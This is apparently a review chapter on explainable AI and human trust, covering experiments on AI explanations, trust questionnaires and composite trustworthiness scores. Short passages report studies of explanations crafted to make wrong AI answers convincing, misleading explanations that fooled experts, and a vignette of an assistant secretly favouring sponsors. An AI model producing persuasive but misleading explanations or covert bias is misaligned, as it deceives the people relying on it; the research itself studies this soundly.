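One of the first experiments used real stakes. In *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), 103 learners in an online course received grades for an essay. Other learners had marked the essays, and an algorithm had adjusted the marks to correct for harsh and lenient markers. One group saw only the final grade. A second group also read how the adjustment worked, and a third read this and saw the original marks. Everyone then answered four questions about their understanding of the grading, its fairness, its accuracy and their trust in the markers, which Kizilcec averaged into a trust score from 0 to 6:

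| | Grade only | Procedure explained | Procedure and original marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

The explanations had no overall effect on trust. Among learners with disappointing grades, trust was higher when they read about the procedure, but not when they also saw the original marks. Kizilcec suggests that the marks either confused people or drew their attention back to the bad result. A similar pattern seems plausible in lending, because a refused applicant has more reason to read an explanation than someone who got the loan. But the groups were small, and the trust score partly measures understanding, which an explanation might raise without affecting trust.

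Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, studied behaviour by having participants guess whether people in American census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, participants could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. Some were also shown a confidence score, which was how often the AI was right about similar people. In this first experiment, with 72 participants, those who saw the scores switched more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. Participants without the scores trusted the AI about equally whether its confidence was high or low.

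A second experiment replaced the confidence scores with charts of SHAP contributions. People who saw the charts switched no more often than people who saw only the prediction, and the charts didn't help them distinguish the AI's reliable predictions from its unreliable ones. However, each of the three groups compared had only nine people, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

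Neither confidence scores nor explanations made the final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the AI was unsure about the same cases that people found hard, so when the AI was probably wrong, the participant had no better answer. Even perfectly calibrated trust improves decisions only if the person knows something that the AI doesn't.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people were slightly more confident in their decisions with AI advice than when working alone, but found no evidence that adding explanations raised their confidence further.

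Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from the American law school entrance test. Everyone who got AI advice also saw the AI's confidence in it. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words LIME picked out as most important. One of the researchers, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, had helped create LIME.

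For the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with LIME's explanation of the predicted answer, so the explanations did not improve accuracy. As in the loan table, explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Explanations written by a human expert did no better overall.

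The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes and so learned to rely on the AI less. Every participant who received AI advice also saw the AI's confidence, so the studies do not show whether explanations would help people who have no other sign that the AI is unsure.

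### Models that people can see through

All of these explanations came after the fact, so someone who agrees with Rudin might expect better results from a model that people can follow directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Some saw the weights and others saw a black box. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every version, so only its presentation could make a difference.

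Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, so the model was more interpretable in the terms of the four-part proposal. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The first experiment also included two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

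These results count against the assumption that people will rely more appropriately on a model they understand better. Interpretable models could still be useful in other settings. A developer with plenty of time could learn from the weights that the model overvalues bathrooms and fix it, whereas participants had to price one apartment after another.

### Misleading explanations

Explanations can also produce trust that a system doesn't deserve. In *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), misleading explanations led domain experts to trust a black-box model that they had good reason not to trust.

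An experiment that finds higher trust can't be counted as a success until someone checks whether the model was good. Most early experiments couldn't apply Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust because they varied only the explanation, not the model.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

By the early 2020s, the evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance was poor. Some researchers had more success by forcing people to think more carefully about the explanations, which supports Afroogh and colleagues' advice to interrupt users with questions.

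*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) provides evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without such interruptions. It argues that the effect depends on how hard the task is and how hard the explanation is to check. For example, a loan officer might need an hour to assess a complicated business loan from scratch. If the explanation points to a line in the accounts that the officer can check in a minute, checking it is a quick way to avoid a mistake. If the explanation is a chart of forty contributions to the score, checking it could take as long as doing the assessment, and the officer may accept the score unchecked.

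This account fits several of the disappointing results. A person has to read a beer review to check the words LIME highlighted, and by then they can judge the review without the AI. The SHAP charts in Zhang and colleagues' study showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction, but not whether the prediction was right. People may have ignored these explanations because checking them was not much easier than doing the task.

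### False trust in language models' explanations

A language model can give fluent reasons for almost any answer, which makes over-reliance a bigger worry. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge a language model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants couldn't easily check the answers themselves. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

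There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generated before answering
- a summary of that trace
- an explanation, written afterwards, of why the answer was right
- an explanation with arguments both for and against the answer

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The fourth column below is the difference between the second and third, and shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

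| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation really helps people tell the difference. Their results support a more favourable view of full traces. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. They judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time, the same rate as with the two-sided explanation. False trust was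 highest with no explanation, although the paper's introduction states that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. In a footnote, the researchers suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it.

The evidence for two-sided explanations is that people accepted 46.9% of wrong answers when they saw such explanations, compared with 54.2% when they saw only the answer. Each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points would often arise by chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. Arguing both sides is still promising, and it is close to what Peters and Visser mean by encouraging healthy distrust, but it needs a larger experiment before a bank redesigns its software around it.

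Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations written to make wrong answers convincing. Their 205 participants rated their trust in 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, on a seven-point scale, and said what they based each rating on. In about 65% of cases, they named the explanation, and average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

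The closeness of 4.53 and 4.59 is alarming, but it probably exaggerates how easily people are fooled. People who spot a mistake often do so from their own knowledge and say so, which removes their ratings from the explanation group. The remaining ratings come disproportionately from people who missed the mistake. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much people would have trusted the wrong answers alone. It does show that when people judge an answer by how convincing its explanation is, their trust is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

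### Language-model descriptions of charts

Language models could also help people read the explanations that other methods produce. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts from XAI methods, including LIME and SHAP, for tasks such as assessing credit risk. Each person rated every chart twice, once by itself and once with a description by GPT-5.6 Sol. The descriptions raised average ratings on five-point scales:

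| | Chart alone | Chart with description |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and people with the least experience of XAI benefited most. A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the predictions more partly because they felt they understood the model better. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that trust and perceived understanding rose, because the researchers couldn't change perceived understanding independently of the descriptions.

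The researchers recorded only how well people felt they understood. Unlike Slack and colleagues in their test of TalkToModel, they didn't check whether people could answer questions about the model. The increase in trust is even harder to interpret, because the model behind each chart was the same with and without the description. A description of a bad model might have raised trust just as much.

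The descriptions also went beyond explanation, because the researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant accuracy improvements. Its description of a chart for inspecting circuit boards mentioned that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. Anyone who reads that has a good reason to trust the system more, even if they learn nothing about how it works. Repeating the experiment with the accuracy figures alone would be useful, since a reliabilist would expect them to account for much of the effect on trust.

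### Short and long explanations

Paterakis and colleagues list contrastive explanations, which say why a system did one thing and not another, among their ten qualities of good explanations. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared them with full explanations. BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague was not in her office. The contrastive explanation of why the agent didn't use a colleague's card has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

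Winikoff analysed 104 responses from participants who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who saw full ones, with median scores of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.0 and 3.17. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than people who saw none.

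Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. If so, the result supports leaving out irrelevant information and counts against the idea that a more holistic explanation is always better. However, participants only read about the robot and the drone. They had nothing at stake if the drone searched the wrong place, so they may not have trusted it in Jacovi and Miller's sense.

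### What short online tasks cannot show

Unlike someone doing an hour or less of paid online work, a loan officer uses the same model for months and eventually sees which borrowers default. The officer also knows more about lending than most participants do, and may have to answer for a bad loan, while participants risk at most a small bonus. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, participants earned five cents for a correct prediction and lost two for a wrong one.

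The AI systems in these experiments are also often unusually inaccurate. Half the answers were wrong in Palod and colleagues' experiment, and three-quarters were wrong in Fan and colleagues'. This gives researchers enough mistakes to study, but people who use a system that fails once in a hundred cases may stop looking for mistakes. An experiment with eight answers can't show whether explanations would keep them alert.

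*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real work by studying 23 experienced trivia players in tournaments with prizes. Teams chose two AI partners from a pool of 16 without knowing how good any of them were. In one part of the game, an AI could answer by itself unless the team muted it, so the team had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the AI's answer. In the other part, the team gave its own answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and made a final choice.

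Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% after seeing the AIs' answers. An AI partner picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Teams rarely over-relied on the AIs. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of cases, and kept a wrong answer when an AI had the right one in 3.9%. Teams also got better at choosing the right AI when the two AIs disagreed, an improvement that might not have shown up in a single short session.

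Explanations seem to have played a small part. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams changed their answers:

| Reason for the change | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| The AIs agreed | 54.8% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% |
| An explanation | 4.4% |
| A confidence score | 2.2% |
| An AI's reputation | 2.0% |

The true share for explanations could be higher, because an observer can record only the reasons that players reveal, and a player may recognise a right answer because an explanation jogged their memory. Players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues recommend such explanations, but they didn't assign them at random. The AIs that cited clues may also have been better in other ways or had easier questions, so the citations may not have caused the improvement.

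They also compared the features of explanations associated with correct answers with the features associated with the answers players chose. A language model's rating of whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question was a good sign that the answer was correct. Players were more likely to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked near the top for both correct answers and players' choices. Players can also check cited evidence easily by looking for the clue in the question.

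Explanations were even less useful when teams decided whether to mute an AI, because the teams had to judge it by its past performance. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have with their AI partners left on, but only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. A track record can guide trust without an explanation, as reliabilists say, though people may respond to it too late or give up on a system too early.

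### A meta-analysis of 90 studies

In a meta-analysis, Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies on explainability and trust. They selected the studies from 1,305 records, found by searching three databases for work from 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This means that only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared) goes along with variation in explainability.

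The studies' results also vary widely around the average. Atf and Lewis report heterogeneity of 78%, so about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, by a rough calculation from their estimate of the size of these differences. Explanations may therefore have no connection with trust in some settings and a fairly useful one in others.

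Atf and Lewis call their main result, a correlation, moderate in the abstract but weak in the text. "Weak" is correct on their own scale, where "moderate" starts at 0.3. A table gives 0.204 under one statistical model and 0.196 under another, but the text gives 0.194 for the second. These differences are too small to matter in practice. A more serious problem is that it's unclear which studies the average includes. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies that didn't report statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies as using qualitative methods, such as interviews and observation, to measure trust. Those studies may also have reported numbers, but Atf and Lewis don't explain how they got correlations from interviews.

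A correlation also can't show that explanations cause trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. If a questionnaire also asks how explainable a system is, someone who likes the system may give high ratings for both. The average also combines all trust, whether or not the system deserves it, so a study in which explanations made people trust a bad loan model would raise the average as much as one in which they made people trust a good model.

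Meta-analyses of accuracy would be more useful to a lender. Truss and colleagues cite one that found explanations improved people's performance, though they add that the effect seems to depend on the task, the explanation and the user's expertise. If some of the studies in that meta-analysis compared people given AI advice with explanations to people with no AI, the advice rather than the explanations could account for the benefit. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, AI advice clearly helped, but adding explanations didn't help further.

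### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how good the AI is compared with the person. When the AI is much better, any explanation that encourages people to agree with it improves decisions. When the two are equally good, an explanation has to help people tell good advice from bad to improve decisions, which is much harder.

Difficulty also matters. Fan and colleagues found that people trusted wrong answers more when the questions were harder. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar each problem was. When people thought they might solve a problem given more time, they judged the answer correctly 47.4% of the time without an explanation and 64.0% of the time with arguments on both sides. When they already knew the answer, they were right 80.0% of the time without an explanation and 61.5% of the time with arguments on both sides. These subgroups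 are small, but it makes sense that explanations would help most when people know enough to evaluate them but not enough to judge the answer without them.

Charts probably helped the circuit-board inspectors because they made checking easier. The chart highlights the part of the board that looks wrong, so an inspector can look there and see whether a component is missing. A loan officer who reads that debt contributed −0.15 has nowhere similar to look. If the explanation named the document behind the debt figure, the officer could verify it more easily and might catch a typing error.

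People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations work. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment found one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time and full reasoning traces 56.5% of the time, but they judged answers slightly more accurately with the traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half were right.

Finally, people start with different levels of trust. In Winikoff's experiment, general trust in technology correlated at 0.52 with trust in the pancake robot and at 0.38 with trust in the drone, both well above Atf and Lewis's average for explainability. Fan and colleagues found that people who already trusted AI highly were among the easiest to mislead. The same explanation could therefore lead a sceptical loan officer to rely on an AI appropriately and a trusting colleague to over-rely on it even more, and an experiment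 that averaged the two might find no effect.

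## Whether trust can be measured as one quantity

Atf and Lewis averaged the results of 90 studies on explainability and trust, which makes sense only if the studies measured roughly the same thing. Software that gives an AI system a single trustworthiness score relies on a similar assumption, but it has to be tested separately. Researchers who measure trust have to find out whether people's answers reflect one attitude or several, while those who score trustworthiness have to work out how to combine test results on different properties, such as fairness and robustness.

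### What trust questionnaires ask

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most popular questionnaire in 2000, for automated systems in general. Seven of its 12 statements are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

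Some researchers reverse the negative ratings, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all 12. Others calculate separate averages for trust and distrust. Suppose an experienced loan officer depends on a model for salaried applicants but has seen it fail badly for self-employed ones, while a new officer has hardly used it:

| | Average of positive statements | Average of negative statements | Average of all 12, negatives reversed |
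|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced officer | 6 | 6 | 4.33 |
| New officer | 3 | 1.8 | 4.33 |

Both officers have the same overall average, although one has strong opinions in both directions and the other has few opinions.

### Whether distrust is just low trust

Factor analysis tests whether a single quantity could produce the pattern of answers. If trust alone drives the answers, two statements should correlate only because both reflect trust. A statement that correlates 0.9 with trust and another that correlates 0.8 with it should then correlate 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with each other. The analysis estimates how strongly each statement reflects trust, calculates the correlation this implies for every pair, and compares it with the correlation in people's actual answers. If the negative statements correlate with each other much more strongly than predicted, a second quantity may also be affecting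 the answers.

Scharowski and colleagues tried this with 1,485 Americans, who each watched two videos. One showed a chatbot and the other a self-driving car, and one of the two systems worked well while the other failed. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian. The researchers compared a model with one quantity and a model with two, using three common measures of fit:

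| Measure | Target | One quantity | Two quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The model that treats trust and distrust as two quantities fits better than the model with one, though it still misses one of the fit targets. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found a correlation of about −0.95 and concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of the same scale.

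Even −0.70 probably overstates how closely trust and distrust are related. The failing systems both lowered trust and raised distrust, which creates a strong correlation across all the videos. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the correlation among people who watched the same video at about −0.46.

But the wording of the questionnaire might explain this result. All the trust statements are positive and all the distrust statements are negative, so people who tend to agree with everything, or who misread negative statements, would produce two groups of answers even if they had only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still advise against adding the two scores. *Beyond Risk Reduction* describes a similar difficulty in a survey in China, where one positive and one reversed statement, both meant to measure belief in AI's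 competence, hardly correlated. Wariness may be different from doubting competence, or people may have found the reversed statement confusing.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of answers to Jian's questionnaire, but reached the opposite conclusion about scoring. They consider an overall average acceptable, partly because the 12 statements have high internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer all the statements consistently, was 0.94.

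This is a weak argument, because alpha can be high when a questionnaire measures two unrelated things. Suppose 12 statements form two groups of six, with a correlation of 0.7 between any two statements in the same group and none between groups. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.32, and alpha is

(12 × 0.32) / (1 + 11 × 0.32) ≈ 0.85

Most researchers would accept a questionnaire with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85, but its total score would combine two unrelated quantities.

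A better argument for the overall average is that it responds to the quality of the system. McGrath and colleagues had people read about good and bad versions of several AI systems, and the good versions got much higher averages every time. The overall average is therefore good enough to tell whether people prefer one system to another. Reporting separate averages for trust and distrust is still safer, because readers can use them to calculate the overall average but can't work backwards from it.

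### Different questionnaires find different parts

Other questionnaires divide trust differently. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) found two factors, cognitive trust (measured by 18 statements) and affective, or emotional, trust (measured by 9). *The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI* used a questionnaire that divided trust into competence, benevolence and integrity, and this division fitted its data well.

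These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number of factors depends partly on the questionnaire. Factor analysis can find only quantities that the statements cover, so a questionnaire with no negative statements can't reveal a separate distrust factor. Some questionnaires also include statements about the system's competence or honesty, which come closer to measuring perceived trustworthiness than willingness to depend on the system.

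Shortening a questionnaire can change what it measures. McGrath and colleagues selected three of Jian's 12 statements for use when people don't have time for all of them: that the person is confident in the system, that the system is reliable and that the person can trust it. All three are positive, so the short form can't separate distrust from a lack of trust. It also has no statement about integrity, although its scores fell when people read about an assistant that secretly favoured sponsors. The weakest of the original 12 statements was "I am familiar with the system", which was only weakly related to the others. This makes sense, because a loan officer can be familiar with a model and still think it is bad.

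### When stated trust and behaviour differ

Even a perfect measure of people's attitudes would not show how they behave. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because it makes things up, reasons shallowly and is bad at mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They had high trust in human experts but relied on them little. According to the paper, trust depended on how much the source seemed to know, while reliance also depended on social factors. For example, a student might ask a chatbot a question they would be embarrassed to ask a professor.

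Questionnaires made for a particular purpose have the same limitation. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports very high internal consistency for the full questionnaire, but the short version correlated only moderately with reliance on the advice.

McGrath and colleagues found a much closer connection between trust and intentions. Trust scores, demographics, people's general tendency to trust and the version of the system they read about together explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people intended to use it. But people stated their intentions immediately after rating their trust, in the same format and about an imaginary situation. Someone who has just agreed that they can trust an assistant would find it odd to say they wouldn't follow its recommendation. McGrath and colleagues recommend testing actual behaviour too.

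An overall trust score can also hide opposite effects. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) compared financial advice written in the style of an AI with advice in the style of an online community. People rated the community style higher for its message and safety but considered its source less knowledgeable. These differences largely cancelled out, and overall trust in the two styles was statistically indistinguishable. A bank that looked only at overall trust would conclude that style made no difference and miss the chance to combine the strengths of both.

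Reliance is also an imperfect measure, because people may follow bad advice as well as good. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance and kept only 22 of 729 search results. Those studies defined and calculated it in different ways, so their results are hard to combine. Twenty of them tested novices, which makes the results hard to apply to experienced loan officers.

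### What a good test of trust needs

In a typical study of explanations, researchers count any increase in people's trust ratings as a success. Miller objects that nobody knows whether the model deserved more trust, and sets four requirements for a better test:

- People do a task with a measurable result.
- They have something to lose if they trust the wrong system, and they know it.
- They can choose whether to rely on the system.
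- The researchers vary how trustworthy the system is.

The first two apply to any test of trust. A test that measures trust through behaviour also needs the third, and a test of an explanation's effect needs the fourth.

In one design that Miller recommends, people first work with a good model and a bad one and see explanations of both. They then choose which model will handle each new task, without seeing its answer. If the explanations work, these people should choose the good model more often than people who saw no explanations. In another design, each person sees only one model and chooses between relying on it and doing the task alone.

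*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows why the fourth requirement matters, although it is about feedback, not explanations. People answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. When they didn't, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. A study with only the helpful assistant could not have shown that people without feedback were unable to tell the two apart.

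Miller also describes an attempt by Philipp Schmidt and Felix Biessmann to measure calibrated trust with one number. They calculate how much information a person's answers share with the model's answers, then divide it by how much information the person's answers share with the correct answers. A result above 1 is supposed to mean too much trust, below 1 too much distrust, and exactly 1 perfect calibration. Miller objects that this measures agreement rather than reliance.

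A worse problem is that the formula can classify perfect judgment as severe distrust. Suppose a model advises a loan officer and is right about 80 applicants in 100, and that "lend" and "refuse" are equally often the right answer. An ideal officer follows the 80 right recommendations and rejects the 20 wrong ones. The officer's decisions match the model's recommendations 80% of the time, which gives 0.28 bits of shared information. They match the correct answers every time, which gives 1 bit. The ratio is therefore only 0.28. An officer who followed every right recommendation and half of the wrong ones would get 10 applicants wrong but score exactly 1.

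### Trust in what, and in what conditions

A single trust score also leaves out what the person trusts the system to do. *Contextual Trust* argues that trust involves the person who trusts, the person or thing they trust, the task, and the context. Its author lent a car to a friend who had recently got an American driving licence in the suburbs, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. The author still trusted him to drive alone near home, but not in the city.

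Context may not be needed as a separate item, since "driving in the city" and "driving in the suburbs" could be counted as different actions. This makes little difference for measurement, because a question such as "Do you trust your friend to drive?" has no good answer either way.

A single score for the loan officer's trust also depends on which applicants the officer sees. Suppose the officer's trust in the model is 6 out of 7 for salaried applicants and 2 for self-employed ones. Averaged over applicants, trust is 5.2 in a branch where 80% are salaried and 2.8 in a branch where 20% are. Moving the officer from one branch to the other would change the score without changing the officer's opinion of the model. A bank would learn more by asking about each group of applicants separately.

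### Building one score for a system

Trustworthiness scores usually need no questionnaire. Testers score a system on several dimensions, choose a weight for each one, and add up the weighted scores. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, do this for AI agents, which are language models that plan tasks and use tools such as a calendar or a flight-booking service. They call the result a Composite Trust Score, but it describes the agent's behaviour and not anyone's attitude. It combines ten scores from 0 to 100:

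| What the score covers | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the user's instruction survives attempts to alter it; whether the tools return correct results | 15% each |
| The plan; the choice of tools; the inputs to the tools; the agent's reasoning about safety | 10% each |
| Accuracy of memory; whether the final answer matches the tools' results; resistance to attacks | 8% each |
| Whether the agent keeps to the expected steps | 6% |

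A weighted sum can still be high when nine scores are good and one is terrible. To prevent this, Nag and colleagues cap the total at 30 if the agent scores 29.9 or less on resisting attacks, matching its tools' results, or keeping to the expected steps.

This limit works, but it can make the total drop suddenly. Suppose an agent scores 30 for resistance to attacks and 95 for everything else. Its total is 0.92 × 95 + 0.08 × 30 = 89.8. If it scored 29.9 for resistance to attacks, its total would be 30. A language model does much of the scoring, so a tiny change in its scores could move an agent from near the top of the table to near the bottom.

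The limit also doesn't cover the two most heavily weighted scores. An agent that scored 0 for preserving the user's instruction and 95 for everything else would still get about 81 overall, even though Nag and colleagues say a failure at that stage invalidates every later stage.

Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average total, 95.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, 22.6. One of the five models also judged all the results, which the researchers list as a limitation. They describe the weights as defaults that still need empirical calibration.

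### The same scores, different winners

The choice of weights can matter as much as the test results. Suppose a lender wants to choose between two loan systems using the dimensions of the four-part proposal:

| | Explainability | Stability | Responsibility | Human-centredness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The lender can combine these scores in several reasonable ways:

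| Method | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| Double weight on explainability | 0.74 | 0.70 | A |
| Double weight on responsibility | 0.58 | 0.70 | B |
| Lowest score only | 0.10 | 0.70 | B |

System A's weighted average is 0.9 − 0.8w, where w is responsibility's share of the total weight, so A scores higher whenever w is below 0.25. More testing would not settle which system is better, because the disagreement is about how much responsibility matters.

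The methods correspond to the two kinds of link in the proposal by Paterakis and colleagues. A weighted sum treats every dimension as increasing trustworthiness, so enough explainability can make up for a lack of responsibility. Taking the lowest score treats every dimension as required for trustworthiness, so strengths can't make up for a weakness. But improving any dimension except the weakest doesn't raise the overall score, and a system that scored 0.1 on everything would tie with system A.

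The proposal contains both kinds of link, so neither method fits it. For example, responsibility requires fairness, but accountability only increases responsibility. A measure of responsibility would fit better if it set a threshold for fairness and gave credit for accountability only above that threshold. Paterakis and colleagues write that trustworthiness first needs explainability, but it's less clear whether they think it also requires each of the other three dimensions. If it requires responsibility, system A is untrustworthy, but if responsibility only increases trustworthiness, A may be as trustworthy as B.

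Scores for different dimensions may also not be comparable. Suppose a tester adopts an easier fairness test, which raises the responsibility scores to 0.3 for A and 0.75 for B. With equal weights, A now leads 0.75 to about 0.71, although neither system has changed and B still scores higher on responsibility.

### Letting many weightings vote

Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, proposes using many sets of weights instead of one. The method, called preference sampling, draws thousands of random sets of weights and finds the model with the highest weighted score under each set. A model's trustworthiness score is the share of sets under which it ranks first. Users can make the sampling favour weights that emphasise what they care about, and can specify how confident they are in those preferences.

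Steinle applied the method to published test results for language models. On one set of tests, GPT-4 won when the weights emphasised robustness, while Llama-2 won when they were equal or emphasised avoiding toxic language.

Steinle also compares preference sampling with Pareto optimality, which rejects a model only if another is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This rule needs no weights, but it can't choose between systems A and B, since each is better on some dimension. In Steinle's tests, the rule never eliminated more than half of the models, and about half of those it kept did not win under any of 100 million random weightings.

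Preference sampling always produced a single winner, but this isn't always an advantage. If all possible weightings are equally likely, A gets about 58% of the votes (1 − 0.75³) and B gets 42%, even though they tie with equal weights. Random weightings give any one dimension less than a quarter of the weight more often than not, which favours a system with a single serious weakness.

The scores also depend on which systems are compared. If the lender adds a third system that beats A by 0.01 on every dimension, A's share falls from 58% to zero, though A is as trustworthy as before. Preference sampling can therefore be used to choose from a list of systems, but not to judge whether any of them is good enough to use.

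### How certain a score is

Any score based on a limited number of tests is uncertain. This matters because such scores are starting to appear in compliance claims and purchasing decisions, as Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) observe in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*. Their SAFE score combines accuracy, how much predictions change when the tester removes features (which they call explainability), and how stable predictions are when inputs change. A "compliance score" is a statistic and doesn't show that a system complies with any law.

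To estimate the uncertainty, they randomly resample the test cases 2,000 times and recalculate all three measurements each time. Using the same resample for all three is important because their errors tend to be correlated. If a test set contains unusually easy applicants, more than one measurement may come out too high. On German credit data with 300 test applicants, the errors were positively correlated for all three pairs of measurements.

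When the measurements contribute equally to the uncertainty, the correct interval for the average is wider than one that assumes independent errors by a factor of

√(1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors. For one of their credit models, a logistic regression, ρ was about 0.35, which would make the interval about 30% wider. Suppose a regulator requires a score of at least 0.70 and a lender reports 0.72. If the lender assumes independence, the interval might run from 0.702 to 0.738 and lie entirely above the threshold. The correct interval would be about 0.697 to 0.743, so the lender could not be confident of passing. In simulations by Sokolov and colleagues, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time when they assumed independence.

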